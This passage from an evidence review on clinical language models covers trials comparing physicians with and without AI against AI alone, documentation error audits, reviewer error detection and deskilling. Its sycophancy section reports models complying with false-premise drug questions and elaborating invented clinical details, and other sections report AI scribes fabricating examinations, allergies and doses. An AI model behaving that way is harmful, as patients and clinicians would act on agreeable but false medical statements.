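Brodeur and colleagues then gave the five cases to o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, which scored 86%. They did not test physicians using o1-preview. The lead of o1-preview over physicians with GPT-4 shows how much the models had improved, but it doesn't show whether a physician using o1-preview would do better or worse than o1-preview alone.

### Changing how the two work together

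If physicians gained little from GPT-4 because they used it badly, a better way of using it should help. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 US physicians and the written cases from the 50-physician trial. The study used a version of GPT-4 set up to make its own assessment, list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and critique both. One group consulted the model from the start. The other group answered alone, pasted its answers into the model and then revised them.

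Physicians who consulted the model first scored 85%, those who consulted it second scored 82%, and those who used conventional resources scored 75%. The order made no significant difference to the overall score, but physicians who consulted the model first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for a patient.

The 75% was the AI-second group's score before it saw the model's opinion. Some of that group's improvement may come from looking at a case twice, since nobody took a second look without AI. The researchers had also told the model to analyze the case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. If a model repeats the physician's mistake, comparing the two opinions will not reveal the mistake.

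The model alone scored 90% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section. Neither physician group's score differed significantly from the model's, but the model's average comes from only 30 answers. Physicians using a structured workflow came close to the model's score but did not exceed it.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model in a simpler workflow. The trial recruited 97 clinicians, mostly French kidney specialists, to diagnose up to ten difficult written cases each. Clinicians in the AI group gave three possible diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise their list. Their final lists included the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

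The AI group was right in only 25.4% of cases before seeing any suggestion, well below the control group. The AI group included more trainees, but clinicians who expect help may also put less effort into a first answer. The control group had no other reference works to consult, so the benefit might be smaller in normal practice.

| Trial and model | Cases | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with model | Model alone |
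|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 6 diagnostic | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, GPT-4 | 5 on treatment and tests | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 | 6 diagnostic | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 10 diagnostic | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The first three rows are scores on a grading scheme and the last is the share of answers that included the right diagnosis, so the rows are not comparable. In each row, clinicians did at least slightly better with the model than without it, though the difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with the model did not do better than the model alone in any row.

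People with less expertise, or with training in using AI, may gain more from an LLM. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those with an LLM diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with an LLM and none of those without got it right, so the students presumably added little to the model's answer. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country where physicians who had taken a course in using AI scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without. Their own trial found no significant link between experience and benefit, but it was too small to rule one out.

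### Measured rates of overriding and correcting

The kidney trial also lets us estimate the rates in the break-even formula. In 178 responses, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The clinician adopted the right diagnosis in 85 of these and left it out in the other 93. Only one of the 69 responses that were right at first became wrong after the clinician saw a wrong suggestion.

Those 69 responses were 25.4% of the AI group's total, so the group must have given about 272. The 93 missed opportunities were about 34% of those. Even if the clinicians had corrected all of GPT-5's mistakes, they would have scored at most 66%, below the 77.1% that GPT-5 scored alone. To beat the model, they would have had to accept more of its good suggestions.

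For radiologists, the bigger difficulty was finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists without AI. They overrode GPT-4 in 6% to 9% of the cases where it was right and in about 70% of the cases where it was wrong.

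GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it gave its reasoning step by step. If the radiologists in this group had found the right diagnosis every time they rejected a wrong one, they would have been right in at least 86% of cases. But Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone did better than every group of radiologists. With p = 0.80 and o no higher than 0.092, the formula implies that r was below about 0.37, so the radiologists replaced fewer than four in ten of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses with the right one, although they rejected roughly seven in ten.

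Written tests underestimate reviewers who notice that something is wrong but need more information to find out what. In a hospital, a radiologist who doubts a diagnosis can ask for another scan or call the treating physician, but a participant in a written test has to guess.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which the *JAMA* essay cites, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues compared people, AI and the two together on many kinds of task. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as the break-even formula would predict. Combinations did relatively well at creating content and worse at making decisions. This gives some support to the ICU panel's choice of level 3 for documentation, but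 Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies only up to June 2023, and most of the AI systems in those studies were not LLMs.

### Emergency patients in Boston

Written cases leave out much of a clinician's work, so studies of real patients are stronger evidence. In the most prominent one, Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with two attending physicians on emergency cases, and the model did better at triage.

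The 2024 preprint, which covered 79 patients instead of the 76 in the published version, shows how the results changed as more information arrived:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First examination by a physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

Each figure is the share of patients whose list of possible diagnoses included the correct one or one very close to it. The two physicians who graded the lists could rarely tell whether a person or a model had written them. The model's lead over the better physician shrank from 11 percentage points at triage to four at admission. Of the two stages, admission is closer to an ICU, where patients have already had many tests.

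The model and the physicians worked from written records, so the study provides little evidence about what someone at the bedside would add. It also had no group of physicians who used o1. Brodeur and colleagues call for further research on how people and LLMs work together. They also say that emergency decisions often concern urgency and immediate treatment more than an exact diagnosis.

Later comparisons have the same gap. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested eight physicians and five AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 150 simulated consultations in Polish. The physicians and the systems worked separately, so the study cannot show whether a physician improves a current model's results.

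### Virtual visits where the AI's advice was available

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) appears to directly compare physicians with AI to AI alone. It examined 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat. The software then suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a physician saw the patient by video. Experienced physicians later rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' final decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the treating physicians' decisions potentially harmful.

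The physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and the researchers do not know how often they did. Caroline Goldzweig, a senior author, called this the study's "major uncertainty", according to ConsultantLive. If most physicians never scrolled down, the study compared AI with physicians working alone. It therefore cannot show that human review makes good AI advice worse.

The study has other limits. The software combined several predictive models with rules from medical guidelines and was not an LLM. It withheld its advice when it had low confidence about whether a patient needed an emergency department. The study excluded 133 such visits, so the AI's score covers only cases where its confidence was high enough to give advice. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health, the company that makes the software, paid for the study, and its employees took part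 in the rating.

The AI's and the physician's decisions were both rated optimal in 58.3% of visits, only the AI's in 18.8%, and only the physician's in 8.8%. Someone who always picked the better of the two plans would therefore have had an optimal plan in 85.9% of visits, compared with 77.1% for the AI alone. Even physicians who made every correction in that 8.8% would have done better than the AI alone only if they replaced fewer than about one in nine of its optimal plans with worse ones (0.088 / 0.771 ≈ 0.114).

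According to the raters, the AI was better at following guidelines, ordering the right tests and noticing warning signs. Physicians were better when a patient's story changed between the chat and the video call, or when they could see something the patient had described wrongly, such as a bleed on the surface of the eye. They also sent fewer young, healthy patients with COVID-19 to the emergency department unnecessarily. Written cases give physicians little chance to show these strengths.

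### The trial in Kenya

The strongest evidence about patient outcomes comes from the Kenyan trial mentioned earlier, at Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda began with fixed rules that reminded staff what to do for some common conditions. The rules did not cover the variety of patients, so Penda turned to an LLM and had to find a way to use it at important decisions without tiring staff with alerts.

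The resulting tool, AI Consult, automatically reads what the clinician enters in the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one, and explains its advice, which the clinician can ignore. An earlier quality-improvement study of about 40,000 visits had linked an almost identical version to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, in a randomized trial in 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya, to work with or without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them after 3 and 14 days to find out whether the treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved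 symptoms, needing emergency care, and dying.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Clinics and clinicians differed, and the AI group's patients were concentrated in some clinics. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. The tool is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit, though it could still have a small one.

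Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may reflect the text of the record more than the patient's care.

Clinicians also often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red-alert cases and judged the tool's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Like the kidney specialists, these clinicians missed much of the benefit. The trial had no AI-only group, so it cannot show whether patients would have been better off if clinicians had always followed the tool's advice.

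### Diagnosis and prescribing

The evidence supports using an LLM as a diagnostic assistant, particularly in a workflow that makes clinicians compare its answer with their own, but it does not support level 3's assumption that clinicians make a strong model more accurate. In most trials using written cases, the model alone did better than physicians using it, and the best workflow only brought physicians close to the model's performance. These results favor autonomous AI for diagnosing from a complete file. The virtual-visit study suggests that clinicians have more to contribute when a patient's story changes or the record is wrong.

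In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models were consistently weakest at listing the possible diagnoses and stronger at the final diagnosis and at management. A physician's review may therefore be more useful early on, when the list of possible diagnoses determines which tests to order, than at the end.

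There is much less evidence on prescribing. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, but the cases covered many decisions besides drugs. Physicians in the virtual clinic sometimes prescribed antibiotics for viral infections, and the AI's plans followed guidelines more closely, but nobody followed up the patients to see whether those plans would have worked better. In Kenya, the tool had no clear effect on whether clinicians chose the correct antibiotic. The estimate was compatible with anything from half to one and a half times the odds of a correct choice. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost, though the researchers only decided to look at this afterward.

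Trials therefore provide little support for the 2024 panel's choice of level 2 for prescribing, and no more support for level 4. None of these trials was large enough to measure how often a physician's review stops a fatal dose. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. The researchers cite an estimate that reliably detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

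### Trials that are still missing

*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a systematic review that found 4,609 studies of clinical LLMs published between January 2022 and September 2025, only 19 of which were prospective randomized trials. Bentegeac and colleagues report that LLMs beat people in only 33% of the review's direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic and the clinicians were experienced.

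None of the trials described here has done any of the following:

- assigned real patients to a clinician, a clinician with an LLM, or an LLM alone, and compared their health afterward
- measured whether physicians improve the decisions of a current model when they can examine the patient
- tested physicians and an LLM together in an ICU
- counted how many rare but dangerous prescribing errors a clinician's review prevents

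Hospitals could fill part of the gap for diagnosis by recording the model's diagnosis and the physician's final one, then waiting for later tests to show which was right. Suppose that in 1,000 patients, physicians correct 50 of the model's wrong diagnoses and replace 30 of its right ones with wrong ones. Only these 80 cases help show whether physicians with the model are more accurate than the model alone. If physician review had no overall effect on accuracy, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so 1,000 patients would be enough to show a benefit of this size.

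Prescribing is harder to study in this way because a patient receives only one treatment. If a physician rejects the model's antibiotic, chooses another and the patient recovers, nobody learns what the model's choice would have done. A trial could instead pick between the two drugs at random whenever the physician and the model disagree and an independent specialist considers both options acceptable. Over many patients, this would show whose choices work better. However, it would exclude the orders that the specialist considers dangerous, which are the ones that review is mainly meant to stop.

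## Errors language models make and how often clinicians catch them

A physician's review stops a dangerous order only if the physician notices what is wrong with it. The ICU panel relied on clinicians to notice errors when it chose level 3 for documentation, where they correct a draft that software could have written alone. Researchers have counted LLM errors in clinical notes in detail, so documentation is a good test of whether review works.

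### Fabrication

An LLM can invent an allergy, whereas a sepsis alarm can only miss a case or give a false alarm. LLMs invent details because they write what is likely to come next, and content that usually appears in clinical notes is likely even when nobody said it. For example, most notes list findings under the heading "Examination", so a model may write findings for a patient whom nobody examined.

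For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to compare 450 LLM-written notes with the consultation transcripts. The doctors found unsupported content in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences and judged that 44% of these fabrications could have changed the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes averaged about 29 sentences each, so even a low rate per sentence produced 84 serious fabrications, or nearly one for every five notes.

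A more recent audit covers AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An LLM searched the notes for errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each important one, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. These are some of the errors, with the harm each might do:

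| What happened in the consultation | What the AI note recorded | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies | An aspirin allergy | Staff withhold aspirin during a heart attack |
| The clinician advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day | The patient takes half the dose |
| The patient still had to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity | An ECG performed that day | Nobody arranges it |
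| The clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics | Two prescriptions | The patient takes both |
| The clinician spoke to the patient by telephone | Findings from a physical examination | The next clinician relies on an examination that never took place |

The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a hospital would often supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. Fox's company, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI, so it has an interest in showing that hospitals need them. However, the researchers published their instructions and all 618 findings for others to check.

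Their most useful result may be how much the error count depends on the standard for confirming an error. The researchers gave the two models a strict instruction to reject any error they could reasonably explain away. When one model received the same evidence with a lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. This may explain part of the variation in published results. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A hospital therefore cannot compare two suppliers' error rates unless they were measured the same way.

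### Omission

A summary has to leave things out, and a model can omit details that matter for a particular patient, such as a penicillin allergy mentioned once in a long conversation. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, clinically relevant sentences that the LLM omitted made up 3.45% of all transcript sentences. The doctors rated 16.7% of omissions as serious, a smaller share than for fabrications, but there were so many omissions that serious ones outnumbered serious fabrications by 286 to 84.

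Product design can also cause omissions. In the scribe audit, one product repeatedly dropped diagnoses that the clinician had stated aloud. In one case, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained the advice and no diagnosis. The other two products had no errors of this kind, so the format of that product's notes probably caused the omissions.

Omissions are more dangerous when the LLM gives advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for these cases by how much they would help or harm the patient. The researchers asked each model for a plan and counted the harmful recommendations and the needed actions it left out. A patient with a suspected urinary infection, for example,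 may need a urine test, an antibiotic and advice on when to come back.

A later version of the paper, with tests from 2026, covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. Following a system's plan to the letter could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, partly because the grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. A physician would usually infer the implied action, but an agent that carried out the plan automatically might omit it.

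Some models also leave out advice on particular subjects. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behavior safer when a person will not stop it), GPT-5.2 scored 4, while the other five models scored 1 or 2.

### Agreement with a false premise

People who rate LLM replies for training tend to prefer replies that do what they asked. A model may therefore comply with a request based on a mistake, even if it answers correctly when asked about the mistake directly. Researchers call this sycophancy.

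In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models about drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. The prompts asked why one was safer than the other, as if Tylenol and acetaminophen were different drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in all 50 cases, although they can match the names almost perfectly. An ICU example would be asking why norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, is safer than Levophed, its brand name.

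The models did much better when the researchers told them that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the drugs' names first. With both instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. But whoever writes such a reminder has to anticipate the kind of mistake. The researchers also retrained GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of proper refusals. It then rejected every false request about a new set of cancer drugs, but complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests.

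These models are old, and newer ones may do better on such simple traps. In a harder test, researchers add a false detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, to an otherwise normal case. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* cites research in which models elaborated on invented details in up to 82% of cases. Respan's *Clinical AI hallucination*, a weaker source because it is a company web page, reports that a 2026 follow-up found GPT-5 did this more often than GPT-4o (65% versus 53%).

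Clinicians' own mistakes can have the same effect. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether 21 models would repeat a harmful next step included in a clinician's reasoning. Repeating a clinician's error makes an LLM less useful as a second opinion, because a physician who already suspects the wrong disease may receive a well-written argument for it.

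### Different answers to the same case

Irrelevant details, as well as wording, can change an LLM's answer. Wu and colleagues measured this by making ten versions of each of their 100 cases. Specialists chose changes that did not affect the correct advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model scored lower on the changed cases, but the scores of tools that looked up references fell less than those of general models.

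A physician who sees only one answer cannot notice this error, because it appears only when the model is run again with the other wording. Repeated runs can also filter out some bad advice. In the experiment with clinicians' reasoning, 10 of the 21 models never consistently repeated a step that could have killed the patient, so keeping only advice that appeared in most runs would have removed all such steps from their answers. The other 11 models consistently repeated at least one such step, which this filter would have kept.

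### Errors that become part of the record

An error in an LLM's draft can spread once a clinician signs it. If the draft records an ECG that nobody performed, the next clinician may see it in the record and not order one, and a second LLM may repeat the false entry in the discharge summary.

None of these studies followed errors through a patient's record, but a calculation shows how they could build up. Suppose that after review a new serious error remains in 5% of daily progress notes, each note starts from the previous one, and nobody corrects old errors. The chance that the record contains at least one serious error after n days is

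1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 5% on the first day, 40% after ten days and 64% after 20. Staff would correct many of these errors in practice, because a bedside nurse quickly notices a wrong ventilator setting. An allergy or an old diagnosis is less likely to come up. Long ICU stays therefore need better review than a single outpatient visit, even if the software makes errors at the same rate.

### Drafts compared with clinicians' own notes

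These rates are a poor argument against AI documentation if clinicians' own notes are worse. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians' notes average at least one error and four omissions. The LLM notes in their study averaged about 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omissions, although the human and LLM counts used different methods.

The largest recent comparison is a London study of discharge summaries, which tell the family doctor what happened in the hospital and what should follow. Goldsmith and colleagues published it in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that 12 doctors judged summaries for 1,294 hospital stays, half written by GPT-4o-mini and half by the clinicians at the time, without knowing which were which. They would have signed 92% of the AI summaries with minor changes or none, compared with 70% of the clinicians'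 summaries.

*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's summary of the paper, also reports the harm ratings. The doctors gave 26.2% of the AI summaries a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. Since the doctors declined to sign only 8% of the AI summaries, they must have accepted at least 18% despite giving them a score of 3 or more, perhaps because they thought a small edit would fix the problem. A high approval rate therefore does not mean that the drafts were safe to send unread.

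The study used old records, so it could not test what busy doctors would have done with the drafts. The median stay was only three days. A smaller study at Stony Brook University covered stays of 7 to 21 days, which are closer to those of ICU patients. UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries* reports that reviewers preferred the LLM summary in 95% of 60 stays. The reviewers found errors in both kinds of summary and no significant difference in the harm those errors could do.

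Other hospitals had less favorable results. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool built into the record system of a Dutch university hospital. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the LLM summaries and 95.5% of the physicians', and the LLM summaries were less complete. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) found similar overall quality across 100 stays in San Francisco. Its LLM summaries were more concise but left out more, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (Camathias, Papp and colleagues, 2026) found human records better than ChatGPT-4o's for 20 children with knee problems.

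The comparison depends as much on the clinicians as on the model. An LLM easily beats a summary that a tired junior doctor writes in five minutes, but has more trouble beating one by a specialist who knows the patient. In London, three in ten of the clinicians' summaries needed more than minor changes, so the model had plenty of room to improve on them.

### Experiments with planted errors

To measure how many errors in drafts reach the patient, researchers need to know which errors are there before a clinician starts reading, not just how many. The simplest way to know this is to plant errors in the drafts.

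*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) measured how often physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians answered simulated messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and only one physician corrected all four.

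Physicians also miss errors in diagnostic advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received sound suggestions for all six cases, and the other half received deliberately wrong ones for three. Physicians who received only sound suggestions scored 84.9%, and the others scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the second group's scores were unaffected on the three cases with sound suggestions, the wrong suggestions lowered their scores by about 28 points on each of the other three.

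Both experiments were small, and participants may pay less attention than they would on a ward because no patient is at risk, or more because they know they are being studied. The physicians answering messages had also never met the patients, whereas a clinician who signs a scribe's note has just spoken to the person it describes.

Fox and colleagues describe a scribe company's own study of real AI notes, which also suggests that clinicians miss many errors. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the company's notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians noticed errors in only about a quarter of the faulty notes, though they may have seen other errors and considered them trivial.

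If each faulty scribe note contained one serious error, and clinicians caught these errors at the same rates as in the message experiment, review would reduce the share of faulty notes from 31% to between 20% and 23%. This is a rough illustration, because the experiments involved different texts and errors, but it shows why a signature on every note is weak evidence that the notes are correct.

TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports on eleven Stanford hospital physicians who worked with summaries drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro during ten weeks of live use. They flagged omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and fabrications in 2%. These flags show that the physicians were reading the drafts, but the figures include only the errors they noticed. The low rate for fabrications could mean either that fabrications were rare or that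 they were convincing enough to be missed.

### What editing removes

Reviewers can also introduce errors, most often by leaving out useful information. In a South Korean study that JUCM summarizes, six emergency physicians worked on discharge notes for 50 cases. Notes they wrote themselves scored 4.03 out of 5 for completeness. Unedited LLM drafts scored 4.34, but the score fell to 4.23 after the physicians edited them.

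Wu and colleagues saw a larger version of this problem when they asked 101 US physicians to write plans for the benchmark cases. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but their chats contained many appropriate recommendations from the model that they left out of their plans. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced better plans than either achieved alone, so each included useful recommendations that the other lacked.

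These physicians averaged 1.8 rounds of messages with the model per case and treated it more like a reference book than a colleague whose whole plan they had to assess. A physician may reasonably leave out a test that adds little. But if most severe LLM errors are omissions and physicians then shorten the text further, their review may make the most common kind of severe error worse.

### Why fluent text is hard to check

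Residents who are unsure of a detail often leave a blank, write a question mark or use a vague phrase in their draft, so the senior physician knows what to check. LLM drafts lack these signs because the model writes invented details as smoothly as true ones. In the scribe audit, a patient said the pain had started yesterday, but the note dated it to mid-morning on August 9, 2026, a false precision that makes the note look more reliable than the patient's own words.

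Checking for omissions also takes longer than checking for fabrications. In Asgari's study, a reader looking for fabrications had to verify about 29 sentences per note, while a reader looking for omissions had to go through a transcript of about 110 sentences. In an ICU, the equivalent of the transcript is a record with thousands of entries, and few clinicians will read all of it to check a one-page summary.

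Attention also declines when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images, as airport baggage screeners do. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did, because people who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner.

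Checking drafts less thoroughly can be a reasonable use of a physician's time when serious errors are rare. Suppose a thorough check takes two minutes. If one draft in three has a serious error, the physician spends about six minutes for each error found. If one in 100 does, the physician spends more than three hours per error while other patients wait. Each remaining error therefore takes longer to find as the software improves.

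This applies to scribes even though a third of all notes contain errors, because most sentences are correct and a physician who misses an error usually never hears about it. A physician who has signed 200 notes and noticed errors in five will conclude that the scribe is right 97.5% of the time, even if another 50 notes were wrong. Because physicians' trust depends on the errors they notice, poor checking makes the software look better than it is.

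### Deskilling

Clinicians can catch errors only while they know what a correct answer looks like. The best-known evidence that AI erodes this knowledge comes from Poland and concerns image recognition, not LLMs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers that had introduced polyp-detection software. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterward.

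A fall of six percentage points is large for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The endoscopists may have come to rely on the software to guide where they looked. But the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain part of the fall. For example, the centers' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts or would reverse after a few weeks without the software.

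The clearest LLM evidence comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), a study that randomly assigned nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students to practice mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat version solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had practiced without GPT-4. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The students were still learning the material, so their situation is closer to a medical resident's than a senior physician's.

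No comparable evidence exists for clinicians who use LLMs over months or years. The kidney specialists who expected help from GPT-5 gave weaker first answers, perhaps because they put in less effort. Effort can return as soon as the software is gone, whereas a lost skill has to be relearned.

The skill at risk in documentation is less obvious than in colonoscopy. A resident who writes a discharge summary has to decide which of 20 problems mattered and which treatment worked, and learns from doing so to see a long illness as a whole. If an LLM writes all their summaries, residents may never learn to notice when one is wrong. A hospital could guard against this by having residents write some summaries unaided and compare them with the model's, but no trial has tested whether that would be enough.

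### Possible remedies

Training alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to judge its output critically, and the wrong suggestions still misled them. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* suggests giving each statement in a draft a confidence score, then removing those that score low or marking them for checking. The paper's models fabricated details in 23% to 25% of summaries of stroke procedures, and often named the wrong side of the brain's blood supply. But a wrong statement can still score high, and Wu and colleagues warn that LLMs cannot reliably signal the limits of their knowledge.

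Asgari and colleagues revised their instructions so that the model used a fixed format, flagged missing information as "unknown" and always documented allergies. Across 25 notes, serious omissions fell from 24 to 10 and serious fabrications from four to one. But having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note raised serious fabrications from four to 25. Hospitals should therefore test every change to a model's instructions, even if it looks harmless.

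Flags can also create automation bias. The two clinicians who checked samples from the scribe audit accepted 32 of the 33 flagged errors that the models had confirmed and all 13 that the models had rejected. Either the models were too strict or, as the researchers acknowledge, clinicians who see a flag tend to accept it.

Linking each sentence a model writes to the part of the record it came from makes fabrications easier to find, because a sentence without a source stands out. It doesn't help clinicians find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link.

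When a model drafts documentation, physicians could write down the main diagnosis, any change in drugs and the most important follow-up before reading the draft, then check that it includes all three. This would catch some of the worst omissions in less than a minute, but no trial covered here has tested it. In the GPT-4 trial that varied the order, physicians who answered before seeing the model's answer had no clear advantage over those who answered after.

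A second model can review the first model's output without becoming less careful when errors are rare. Wu and colleagues had models review each other's plans and found that this reduced potential harm when a strong model did the final review. Teams of models from different developers did better than a model that reviewed its own work, presumably because they did not share all the same gaps. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, several models working together on stroke cases had a fabrication rate of 20.6% and an omission rate of 24.5%, compared with 33.6% and 38.5% for a single model.

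These improvements are large but still leave far too many errors for unsupervised stroke treatment. Automated checkers also seem better at confirming what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks. Fox and colleagues cite a checker that agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in hospital summaries, but they devote a companion paper to what they call "omission blindness" in LLM reviewers.

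A hospital could keep physicians alert by planting errors in a few drafts each week, provided the software removes them before the note enters the record. Airports do something similar with baggage screeners, inserting images of weapons into scans and then immediately telling the screener that the weapon was not real. Physicians would find errors more often, which should counter the decline in attention, and would learn which planted errors they missed. The hospital could also measure how often physicians catch each type of error.

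### What level 3 requires for documentation

Even the better AI drafts of clinical notes contain errors that could harm a patient. The experiments with planted errors suggest that reviewers catch only a minority of errors through ordinary reading, and the Korean results suggest that editing can also remove useful content.

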